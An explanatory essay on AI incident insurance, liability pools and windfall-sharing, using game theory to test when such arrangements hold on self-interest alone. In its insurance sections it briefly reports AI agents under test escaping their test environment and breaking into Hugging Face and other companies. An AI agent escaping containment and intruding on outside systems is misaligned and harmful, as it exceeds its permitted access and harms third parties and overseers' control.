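# Which AI insurance and windfall-sharing arrangements can rest on self-interest alone

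## The arrangements, the parties and what can hold them together

AI insurance and windfall-sharing arrangements are agreements that commit AI companies or states to pay others after an AI accident, or after AI has made somebody extraordinarily rich. Insurers already sell policies against the mistakes of AI software, but most arrangements are still proposals, such as a common fund for AI disasters and a pledge to give away part of any enormous AI profits. The central parties are developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

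Each arrangement requires a developer or a state to pay, now or later. It needs a reason to join and a reason to keep paying once the bill is large, and a good reason for the first may be a bad one for the second. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of one day earning $5 trillion a year from AI. Under their proposal, a promise to donate part of those profits has an expected cost of about $649 million on the day the company signs, roughly 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. If the profits arrive, the company owes about $488 billion every year. A board that was glad to sign at the expected cost might well look for a way out once the full amount was due.

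### What each arrangement does

Market incident insurance is the most familiar arrangement. A company pays a premium, and an insurer covers losses from AI incidents, whether they are the company's own losses or claims that others bring against it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. As Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains, a victim in Hugging Face's position can claim repair costs and lost business on its own cyber policy. The company that ran the agents needs liability cover against the victim's claims, and that cover generally applies only if the victim alleges a wrongful act. Cowbell, a US insurer, plans to sell a policy that combines both kinds of cover to small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents, starting in January 2027, according to National Law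 Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Members pay into a fund that covers whichever of them has a loss, and if the fund runs short, the mutual can make a call, or demand more money from them after the event. Benjamin Franklin founded the first American mutual fire insurer in response to devastating house fires (Fortune, 2025). Rivals can also run a mutual together. The largest US law firms have their own mutuals, even though they compete hard for clients and could have bought liability insurance commercially (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A captive is also owned by the party it insures, but it has only one owner, so it doesn't spread that owner's losses across anyone else.

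Legislators can also create a liability pool and make membership compulsory. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a nuclear power plant buys $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large power reactors in the country must cover the excess, even if their own plants were not at fault. They pay an equal share for each reactor, up to about $158 million (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the whole pool at more than $16 billion. A proposal in Lawfare would similarly make AI developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company can pay.

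A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above a set amount. The United States has one for terrorism. Private insurers pay claims first, and the Treasury refunds part of the money if it has certified the attack, the attack caused more than $5 million in losses, and terrorism losses for the year exceed $200 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* records that the Treasury had never certified an attack, so the programme had paid nothing, but insurers had kept selling terrorism cover with the backstop in place.

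A windfall clause takes effect after success rather than an accident. A developer commits in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could have produced them. The money might pay to retrain people who lost their jobs to AI, or support them while they look for other work.

Benefit-sharing applies the same idea between states. According to *Democratising AI* (2023), one aim of spreading AI profits is to avoid widening the gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag. For example, the United States could promise to give 2% of its tax revenue from AI companies to countries with no AI industry. The counterpart for losses would be a promise to compensate those countries for AI accidents that start in the United States.

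### Liability, and the ways insurance goes wrong

A developer has little reason to insure against other people's claims unless the law might make it pay them. Under negligence, a person who causes harm pays only if he failed to take reasonable care, so a careful driver whose tyre bursts without warning usually owes nothing to the cyclist he hits. Under strict liability, he pays even if he took care, so a firm that blasts rock with dynamite pays for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it laid the charges. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The choice between these rules matters for insurance because insurers can influence a company's care for outsiders only to the extent that the company is liable for harming them, as Trout (2025) points out in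 *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*.

Moral hazard is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. A driver with full theft cover, for example, is less careful about locking the car. Insurers respond by making customers bear part of each loss and by checking what they do. Trout expects the problem to be worse when the policy covers harm to other people. This seems right, because people with good medical insurance still worry about breaking a leg, but they have less reason to worry about injuring a stranger if their insurer will pay for it.

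Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest parties to seek cover and of the safest to leave. For example, people with bad teeth are keen to buy dental insurance. Their claims push up the premium, people with good teeth cancel, and the premium goes up again. This happens because the insurer can't tell its customers apart, which is especially hard to do with AI. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safety controls that customers describe exist.

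A party is judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay for all the harm it might cause, and so has no financial reason to care about the part it could never pay. A man with $5,000 who drives without insurance can lose at most $5,000, whether he injures one person or twenty. Large companies are in the same position when the disaster is large enough. A developer with $100 billion in assets would lose the same amount in a $100 billion catastrophe as in a $1 trillion one. It also has no selfish reason to insure the other $900 billion, since the premium would protect only people it could never have compensated. Trout concludes that only a legal requirement will get such a company to buy that cover.

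Correlated losses hit many policyholders at once, so pooling spreads them poorly. Suppose a thousand houses each have a 1% chance of burning down this year. If the fires are independent, the insurer should expect about ten and will almost never see more than twenty. If the houses stand wall to wall in one dry valley, it is more likely to see no fires for decades and then a thousand. The average is the same, but an insurer with money for twenty houses survives only if the fires are independent. AI looks like the valley, because thousands of unrelated businesses build on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, lists this concentration as one reason AI is becoming harder to insure.

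### What the parties want

Developers want protection from a bill that could ruin them, at a price that doesn't give an advantage to rivals who stay out. They may also want a policy to reassure regulators and investors. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers sell the major AI companies policies that can be far smaller than the possible loss. Even a policy like this is reassuring, because an outside party has examined the risk and put money on its judgement. A developer can therefore have a selfish reason to buy cover that would do little for the victims of a catastrophe. Full cover may not exist at any price. Anthropic warns in its stock-market listing filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident.

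Insurers want premiums to exceed claims over the years and losses to be predictable and survivable. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers them as judges of risk to safety auditors the developer selects, because insurers lose their own money when they misjudge a risk. The same motive can lead an insurer to refuse to cover AI at all, and many have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their standard policies.

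A developer's shareholders want assurance that one accident won't wipe them out, and other investors might take on the accident risk for a fee. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes doing this through catastrophe bonds, in which investors put money into a fund, collect high interest, and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. The proposal assumes investors would demand 10% to 14% a year for a risk that would cost them 2% of their money in an average year. Unlike most hurricanes, a serious AI disaster would probably move the stock market, so bondholders would lose on the bond just as their technology shares fell, and they will want payment for that too.

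Possible victims want compensation, but would much prefer that the accident never happened. Customers have some leverage over a developer because they can negotiate a contract or take their business elsewhere, but bystanders have none. Developers, users and the firms between them can divide liability by contract as they like, but an outsider whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack has no contract with any of them. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) therefore treats harm to third parties as the exception to freedom of contract, in its *Liability and Insurance Comments* on a draft report by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. So an arrangement can serve everyone who negotiated it without covering the people who need it most.

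Governments want AI industries to grow, victims to be compensated and taxpayers to be spared the bill, but these goals conflict. The Price-Anderson Act capped nuclear operators' liability, which helped attract private investment. A company also has less reason to be careful if the government seems likely to rescue it when it fails, which Trout calls charity hazard. Control over insurance can also give a government power over others. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance. In 2012, as CSIS recounts, the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports plummeted.

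### Self-interest, shared values and enforcement

Given what these parties want, three things can make one of them pay. The most obvious is self-interest. The party is better off paying once it counts everything it would lose by refusing, such as future cover, its place in the pool or the trust of its trading partners. An arrangement is self-enforcing when this is true of every party and no outside body compels anyone.

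Shared values mean that a party cares what happens to others, and so gets some value from paying them. A developer whose directors care about poverty gives up less by sending a billion dollars to the poor than by sending it to a cause they don't care about. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) mathematically models companies racing to build powerful AI. In the model, how much a donor values the money it donates depends on how the scheme chooses its causes.

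Enforcement is compulsion from outside the arrangement. It may come from the ordinary contract courts, which can order an insurer to pay a valid claim, or from a law or treaty made for the purpose. For example, the US regulation on nuclear insurance, in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), requires operators of large power reactors both to carry the $500 million of private cover and to commit to paying a share of any losses above that amount after an accident.

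Even an ordinary private insurance contract relies partly on enforcement by the courts. An insurer that has collected $1 million a year from a developer for ten years, and then faces a valid claim for $300 million, would save a great deal of money by refusing it. Concern for its reputation may or may not be enough to make it pay, but the developer doesn't have to rely on that, because a judge can order payment.

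"Self-interest alone" therefore has a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, no court can compel payment, so the arrangement fails unless it is self-enforcing. Agreements between powerful states are the clearest example. If the United States stopped paying under the 2% promise imagined above, no court could make it pay. In the looser sense, the parties can sign contracts that ordinary courts will enforce, but no special statute or treaty makes anyone join or pay. The looser sense also assumes ordinary accident law, which exposes a developer to liability it can insure against but doesn't require it to buy insurance.

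Market insurance, a voluntary mutual and a windfall clause can all be designed to meet the looser standard. Courts can help enforce payment, but nobody can sue a developer for declining to sign. Even their help with payment is limited. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would escape a windfall clause through contractual loopholes or creative accounting, or would simply refuse to comply, and they concede that the clause probably cannot deal with deliberate defiance on its own. A compulsory pool meets neither standard, because it exists to bind parties that would otherwise stay out or refuse to pay.

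Real arrangements often mix these supports, which makes it easy to give self-interest too much credit. The US nuclear utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must also join an industry body that inspects their plants. The industry polices itself partly because it benefits from doing so. But Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, attributes the success of this self-policing partly to a persistent threat of regulatory action, along with peer pressure and the knowledge that an accident at one plant would cause the public to lose trust in all of them. Without a regulator, some utilities might still submit to inspection by their competitors, but we can't tell how many because the industry has always had one.

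## How to test whether an arrangement holds on self-interest

A designer can check whether self-interest is enough by asking four questions about an arrangement, in this order:

1. Does each party gain by joining?
2. Does each party comply when its payment falls due?
3. Does the arrangement survive once the parties learn whether they are safe or risky, ahead or behind?
4. Can the others see a breach, and is it in their interest to punish it?

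An arrangement is self-enforcing only if every party is better off staying each time it could leave. One party with a good reason to leave can be enough to end the arrangement for everyone.

### Joining

A party passes the joining test if it is better off inside the arrangement than outside, given who else joins. A pool is usually worth more to each member when it is larger. Suppose a pool costs each developer $40 million a year in fees and inspections, and gives it protection worth $8 million a year for each other member. A developer gains $16 million a year if seven others join but loses $16 million a year if only three do, so it stays out if it expects only three. The same eight developers could therefore form a pool or fail to form one, depending on how many others each expects to join.

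A large membership can also be a reason to stay out. If the members pay for safety research that makes everybody's AI safer, an outsider gets the research for free. Treaties between states have the same problem. The test should therefore compare joining with staying out while the others go ahead. A developer may prefer to stay out even if it would much rather have the pool than no pool.

### Keeping a promise year after year

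Joining an arrangement is often easy, and the harder question is whether a party will keep its promise later. The usual model for this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers have promised each other to run expensive safety checks every year. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3 (R, for reward). If only one breaks it, the one that breaks it gets 5 (T, for temptation) and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1 (P, for punishment).

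In a single year, each developer does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the promise, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it. Both therefore break it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

Repetition can change this, because each developer can threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single breach. Let δ be the discount factor, which is what a benefit one year ahead is worth today, between 0 and 1. A developer that keeps its promise gets R every year, which is worth R/(1−δ) today. A developer that breaks it gets T this year and P every year after that. It therefore keeps the promise if

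R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Cooperation lasts if a benefit next year is worth at least half as much as the same benefit today.

The discount factor also has to include the chance that the relationship ends. In AI, one developer might get so far ahead that it never needs the others again. Suppose a developer values money a year away at 0.95 of money today, and there is a 30% chance each year that the race ends for good. Next year's cooperation is then worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 of this year's, and the promise holds. If the yearly chance of an ending is 50%, the figure is 0.475 and the promise fails. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so developers could cooperate for years and then stop simply because they have come to think the end is near. (This assumes that nobody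 is rewarded or punished after the race for what they did during it.)

### Insurance that no court enforces

In the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to defect is the same every year, but insurance is harder because members may owe almost nothing for ten years and then a great deal at once. Much of the theory comes from economists who studied poor farming villages, where households help each other after a bad harvest even though no court would make them. In *Reciprocity without Commitment*, Coate and Ravallion (1993) modelled two self-interested households that face separate risks and deal with each other repeatedly. They calculated the most help the two could sustain and how far it fell short of full insurance.

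Why would a household with a good harvest give anything to a neighbour it doesn't care about? In the model of Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, it gives because it is sure to be poor again one day and will want help then. It hands over its share only if

satisfaction today after paying + value of staying in ≥ satisfaction today after keeping everything + value of going it alone.

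In a small example from Kocherlakota, one of two households, picked at random each year, gets the entire harvest and the other gets nothing. A household's satisfaction is the square root of what it eats, so the first sack of grain is worth more to it than the tenth. The discount factor is 0.5. An even split every year would be the best insurance, but the household with the harvest won't agree to it, because the split is worth about 1.41 to that household, while keeping the harvest and living without insurance from then on is worth 1.5.

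With the same numbers, the lucky household is still willing to hand over up to 36% of the harvest each time, and it would agree to an even split if the discount factor were at least 0.59. The main result about insurance without commitment is that members contribute only up to the value of their future membership, so they share small losses fully and large losses only in part, or not at all.

*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) models payments that depend on who helped whom before. In one example, each of two households has a 10% chance every year of losing half its income. If their discount factor is above 0.965, they end up sharing losses fully. Below 0.855, they share nothing. In between, the household without a loss gives less than full insurance would require, and the other pays it back a little each year until one of them has another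 loss.

Repayments let households sustain sharing at a lower discount factor, because the helper gets something back even if it never has a loss of its own. If the households had to follow the same rule after every loss, regardless of past help, they would share nothing until the discount factor reached about 0.92. An AI pool could build in repayment by charging a member higher premiums after it has received a payout.

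These thresholds are far above the 0.5 of the prisoner's dilemma because losses are rare, so a household pays now for help it may not need for a decade. The developer whose discount factor of 0.665 was more than enough for cooperation on safety checks would not share any losses in this example.

### What the village data showed

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on six years of records from 106 households in three villages in southern India. If the villagers had pooled their risks completely, a household's share of village consumption would not have changed when its share of village income did. It changed by about 28% as much in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara, so the villagers insured each other against most, but not all, of the changes in their incomes.

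The limited-commitment model fitted these records better than either full insurance or no insurance in all three villages. But when Ligon and colleagues fitted it to the changes in consumption, it predicted a response of about 12.5% to 13% everywhere, which is close for Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the true figure for Aurepalle. It also predicted much more inequality than the villages had. *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (2015) notes that the standard model tends to predict more insurance than people have.

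The records are weaker evidence that self-interest alone kept households helping each other. A household that refused to help might lose future help, but it might also face its neighbours' disapproval or a telling-off from the village council. Ligon and colleagues allowed for those extra penalties and estimated their size in two ways. Under one method, households behaved as if the penalty were a permanent cut of 12% to 21% in their consumption, while the other method put it close to zero.

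Shared values may have helped too. Ligon and colleagues report that Foster and Rosenzweig found altruism made sharing easier to sustain in India and Pakistan, while Lund and Fafchamps found little sign of altruism among rice farmers in the Philippines. The evidence is fairly good that people share less when nobody can hold them to an agreement, but it is mixed on why they share as much as they do.

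Villages also have advantages that AI developers lack. Neighbours can see each other's fields, and their families expect to live side by side for generations.

### The largest call a member would pay

The same reasoning gives a quick estimate of how much a voluntary pool can raise after an accident. Suppose membership is worth $50 million a year to a developer, after subtracting the premiums and calls it expects to pay. If it refuses a call, the pool expels it for good and it loses this benefit from next year onwards. The most it will pay is

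$50 million × δ/(1−δ).

At a discount factor of 0.9 this comes to $450 million, and at 0.5 to $50 million. The developer, whose discount factor is 0.665, would pay about $99 million.

With ten such members at 0.9, the pool can raise $4.5 billion. If an accident costs $10 billion and the rules call for $1 billion from each member, every member does better by refusing. The pool collects the $4.5 billion only if its rules cap each call at an amount the members would pay. A pool that promises to cover losses of any size can therefore raise less money than one that limits its coverage.

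The limit can also fall just when the pool needs the money. If a terrible accident makes members expect the pool to close soon, or regulators to shut down much of the industry, membership might be worth only $20 million a year. The largest voluntary call then drops from $450 million to $180 million.

Anything that makes it easier to live outside the pool has the same effect. *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* notes that a villager may be able to look for work in the city or share risks with a smaller group of relatives. A developer might buy a commercial policy or start a smaller pool with its most careful rivals. Government help also counts. Ligon and colleagues describe work by Attanasio and Rios-Rull, who found that compulsory public insurance can reduce private risk-sharing because being left out of the private arrangement hurts less. If a government backstop cut the value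 of membership from $50 million to $30 million a year, the largest call would fall to $270 million.

### What money paid in advance changes

A pool can raise the limit by collecting collateral before anything goes wrong. Suppose each member puts $200 million into escrow, an account run by a third party. A member that refuses a call then loses its deposit as well as its membership. The largest call it would pay rises from $450 million to $650 million at a discount factor of 0.9, and from $50 million to $250 million at 0.5. The deposit raises the limit by the largest proportion for members who care least about the future, because they would lose the money immediately.

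*Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov, 2026) models an insurer that can take part of a customer's income before either knows whether the year will be good or bad. In the model, even a small prepayment improves the insurance the customer can get, and a large enough one makes full insurance possible.

If tying up $200 million in collateral costs a member $8 million a year in lost opportunities, membership is worth $42 million a year instead of $50 million, and the largest call is $578 million. A member with better uses for its cash might fail the joining test. The escrow holder also has to hand over the money when a member objects, which normally requires an ordinary contract court to enforce the agreement. An arrangement that relies on such a court rests on self-interest only in the looser sense. Karaivanov suggests that self-executing computer code could release the funds instead,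 but the code would still depend on an outside party to report what had happened.

One member can also pay another to keep to the agreement. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) proposes payments that a party receives only if it sticks to the agreed behaviour. The payer will offer up to the amount it would lose from a breach, and the receiver will accept if the offer covers what it would gain from one. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that breaches gains 2 and the other loses 3, so a payment between 2 and 3 could make the promise hold even in a single year. The promise to pay has to hold too, so the money must already be in escrow or a court must be able to order its payment.

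### When parties learn where they stand

An arrangement can look fair to everyone when they sign it and terrible to one of them a year later. Suppose two developers agree to split all their accident losses equally. Each thinks it has a 5% chance of a $1 billion loss in any year, so each expects to lose $50 million a year with or without the deal. Sharing makes the losses less extreme, which we'll suppose is worth $15 million a year to each developer, so both sign.

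Then better safety tests show that one developer's true risk is 1% and the other's is 9%. The safer developer would expect to lose $10 million a year on its own, but under the deal it still expects to pay $50 million. The extra $40 million is more than the $15 million it gains from sharing, so it leaves. This is adverse selection, caused here by better information about safety. A pool that inspects its members to prevent moral hazard may therefore reveal differences in risk that lead some of them to leave.

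Charging each member according to its risk fixes the problem if the pool can measure risk well enough. Otherwise, the developers could sign a multi-year contract before either takes the tests. Whichever developer turns out to be safer will later want to leave, so a court must be able to hold it to the contract.

Learning who is ahead threatens a sharing arrangement more than learning who is safe. The households in Kocherlakota's model share because they know that one with a good harvest this year could easily go hungry next year. A developer with a commanding lead in AI may never fall behind again, in which case it gains nothing by sharing with its rivals, even if it was glad to promise to do so when the race was close.

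A designer should repeat the joining and compliance tests for each position a party might end up in, especially those of the safest member and the winner. Testing only the average member can miss problems, because the average member is rarely the one that leaves.

### Seeing a breach and punishing it

All of these calculations assume that the others notice a breach at once. If they take two years to notice, the breaker gets the temptation payoff twice before it is punished. The condition becomes δ² ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), so the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, and the developer whose δ is 0.665 would now cheat.

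Some breaches are easy to see, such as a pool member failing to pay a call for contributions. It is much harder to tell whether a developer skipped half of its safety tests, or whether an accountant made a windfall look smaller than it was. Collateral may not help. In Karaivanov's model, prepayment is useless when the insurer can't observe income, because a customer who has had a good year can claim to have had a bad one and collect the payout. This is also true when the customer can both hide its income and walk away.

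The other members must also want to carry out the punishment, and they may not, because expelling a member means losing its premiums and its help with the next accident. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishment after a breach leaves each developer with 1 a year when each could be getting 3, so if the breaker apologises and proposes a fresh start, the victim gains by accepting. A breaker that expects to be forgiven can therefore expect 5 this year and 3 a year from then on, which is better than the 3 a year it would get by complying, so the threat does not deter it.

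This objection is serious, but Ligon and colleagues show that the members don't need to end the arrangement after a breach. They can let the breaker remain a member, but on the worst terms it would accept. This gives the other party the best deal it could get, so it has no reason to soften the punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the breaker could do penance by keeping its promise for a year while the victim breaks its own. The victim gets 5 that year, so it would turn down an early return to cooperation, which gives it 3. One year of penance deters a breach only if the discount factor is at least 0.67, so it narrowly fails for the developer, whose discount factor is 0.665. Two years works for any discount factor above about 0.58. An AI pool could do something similar by making a defaulter pay double premiums for a few years.

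Mild punishments support less sharing. Saunders (2007), in *Sharing Risk Efficiently under Suboptimal Punishments for Defection*, studies risk-sharing without the usual assumption that the group imposes the harshest punishment available. In the pool where membership is worth $50 million a year, if the members would expel a defaulter for only three years, the largest voluntary call at a discount factor of 0.9 is about $122 million, compared with $450 million for permanent expulsion. A designer should assume the punishment that the members would really carry out, which may be much milder than the one in the rules.

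### Why passing is not a guarantee

An arrangement can pass all four tests and still never start, because many other outcomes can also last. Under the folk theorem, a game theory result about repeated dealings, almost any outcome can last if the parties are patient enough and each gets more than they could secure alone. Kocherlakota proves a version for insurance, in which any way of fully sharing harvests that both households prefer to relying on their own can last if they are patient enough.

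The theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. Two households that never help each other are also in a stable situation, however patient they are, because a household that expects no favour in return only loses by giving.

Unfair outcomes can last too. Suppose one developer keeps its promise every year and the other keeps it only every second year. The reliable developer gets an average payoff of 1.5 a year and the other gets 4. If the alternative is 1 a year for ever, the reliable developer is still better off accepting this.

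The four tests are therefore better at ruling arrangements out than at predicting success. If an arrangement fails one of them, self-interest won't sustain it. If it passes them all, it can last once the parties expect it to, but Kocherlakota doesn't try to explain how they would come to expect that. A clear written agreement probably helps even when no court will enforce it, because everyone then knows which of the many possible outcomes to expect and what counts as a breach.

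### Which support repairs which failure

A better design, such as smaller calls or fairer premiums, is enough to fix some failures. When redesign isn't enough, the support an arrangement still needs depends on which question was answered "no".

| Question that fails | Support that could repair it |
|---|---|
| Does each party gain by joining? | A law or treaty that makes membership compulsory. Shared values can be enough if the party cares about the people the arrangement protects. |
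| Does each party comply when its payment falls due? | Ordinary contract courts, if the party signed a contract and can afford to pay. Shared values also help. |
| Does it survive once parties learn where they stand? | Ordinary contract courts, if the parties signed a long contract before they knew. If they already know, a law or treaty that keeps the safe and the successful inside. |
| Can the others see a breach, and do they gain by punishing it? | A law or treaty that gives an outside body the power to inspect and to impose penalties. Shared values are the only support that works when nobody is watching. |

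## Buying incident insurance on the open market

A developer that fears the cost of an AI accident can try to buy insurance against it. This requires only a policy that both sides want to sign and a court that will make the insurer pay a valid claim, with no new law or cooperation between rivals. It therefore rests on self-interest in the looser sense. The extent of the protection depends on how much cover developers want and how much insurers will sell.

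### How much cover a developer wants

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $500 billion of harm, and a new precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution is worth 0.5% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion a year, to society. The developer's owners can lose only the $50 billion the company is worth, so the precaution is worth 0.5% of $50 billion, or $0.25 billion a year, to them. They will refuse the precaution if it costs between $0.25 billion and $2.5 billion a year, even though society would gain from it.

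Full insurance would correct this, but the owners don't want it. A policy for the whole $500 billion would cost at least $5 billion a year, the average yearly harm before the insurer adds anything for expenses and profit. It would save the owners only $0.5 billion a year, their expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $50 billion. If they did hold such a policy, and the insurer could see how careful they were, the precaution would cut their premium from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. They would then pay up to $2.5 billion for the precaution, exactly what it is worth to society. This is the case for making insurance compulsory, which requires a law.

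Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies take less care when they couldn't pay for the harm. He also notes an opposite effect, which is that owners have some reason to spend more on safety because, if the disaster happens anyway, the victims would have taken that money. This effect is small when disasters are rare. In the example, it raises the most the owners would spend on safety from $250 million to about $251 million.

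The biggest developers are now richer than the one in the example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company is expected to be valued at more than $1 trillion. Victims could not collect $1 trillion, though, because the share price would collapse after a disaster. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points out that a loss of investor confidence can itself leave a company unable to pay.

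But owners who stand to lose $1 trillion of share value have a strong reason to prevent the disaster, whatever the courts would make them pay. So the judgment-proof argument is weaker than it looks as a reason to expect too little care, at least for accidents that would ruin the company and that people could trace to it. The argument is still sound in predicting that owners have little reason to buy insurance, since a policy that pays the victims does little to save the share price.

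Demand is strong for cover against losses that a developer would survive and have to pay for. The chief executive of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Hindustan Times carries, that the largest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". As a seller of AI insurance, he has a reason to describe an unmet need, but what developers have managed to buy supports his claim.

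### What insurers will sell

Many insurers are trying to exclude AI from the policies they already sell. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, a review of state records found that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, all for commercial general liability, the standard policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

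Much of the wording comes from Verisk, a company that writes standard forms for the industry. One of its exclusions removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for defamation and similar harms, and another applies to harm from a company's products and finished work. National Law Review expects similar exclusions to spread to other kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors. An exclusion of claims "arising out of" AI output removes much more cover than an exclusion of claims "for" it, because it could apply to a warehouse accident in which an AI system only drew up the rota.

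Insurers exclude AI because they are already covering it without charging for it. Most older policies don't mention AI, so a court might decide they cover it. The industry calls this silent cover, and the insurance broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry. An exclusion lets an insurer keep a customer who uses AI without taking on a risk it never priced. Marsh, the largest broker, objects that exclusions will lead to more disputes, and says it will advise its clients to leave insurers that impose them.

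Insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but the coverage is small. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) adds that sources disputed the figure and treats $300 million as the upper end. That is 0.5% of the roughly $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors. The company was considering setting aside some of that money to pay claims itself, which is sometimes called self-insurance. OpenAI would still bear those losses, because the money was already its own.

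Anthropic has had similar trouble. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it offered shares to the public, shows that the company has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without any upper limit, and that the cost of insuring its directors is rising. In a passage that National Law Review quotes, Anthropic warns that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly so that shareholders can't later say they weren't warned, so the warning is poor evidence that a disaster is likely. It is better evidence about the insurance market,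 because Anthropic has tried to buy the cover.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic survey of the insurance on offer. It checks 55 ways an AI system can cause a loss, such as inventing facts or obeying instructions hidden in a web page, against 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that the market is dividing by type of risk rather than simply growing or shrinking. Some insurers cover models whose performance declines over time, others cover invented facts or copyright claims, and others cover deepfakes. The survey relies on insurers' public statements, so it shows what they advertise and not what they would pay.

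According to Leung and colleagues, the risk that is new to insurance is the failure of a model that thousands of businesses share. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to 2,000 businesses that all use the same model. A mistake at one business would cost the insurer $10 million, but a failure of the model at all of them at once would cost it $20 billion. The report therefore advises insurers to exclude failures by the model's supplier for now, which would leave those businesses without cover when they were most likely to need it.

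The supply of insurance could also shrink suddenly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or cut back sharply, and building projects stalled because banks would not lend without that cover. Most policies last only a year. A court can make an insurer pay claims under an existing policy, but it can't force an insurer that has learned something alarming to renew. Market insurance therefore fails the third test, which is whether an arrangement survives once the parties learn where they stand.

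AI insurance policies have almost no payout record, so buyers can't yet judge how well they pay. AI agents under test broke into several outside companies in 2026, but no insurance payout for any of those incidents had become public by late in the year. The Wall Street Journal's October account of the incidents mentions none. This doesn't show that cover failed, because insurers may have paid privately or the claims may still be open.

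### When insurance makes a company safer

People hope that insurance will compensate for losses and also make customers more careful, since insurers lose money when their customers have accidents. To explain when this happens, Trout compares moral hazard, which makes customers less careful, with the insurer's efforts, which make them more careful. The insurer can inspect the customer, charge less for safer behaviour, require certain precautions, leave the customer to bear part of each loss, and refuse to pay when the customer broke the terms.

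Suppose a developer could cause a $10 billion accident, which it could afford to pay for. A precaution costing $30 million a year would cut the annual chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. Without insurance, the precaution saves the developer $50 million a year on average, so the developer takes it. With full insurance from a company that can't tell whether the precaution is in place, the precaution saves the developer nothing, so the developer doesn't take it. If the insurer can check, taking the precaution lowers the annual premium from about $100 million to $50 million, so the developer takes it.

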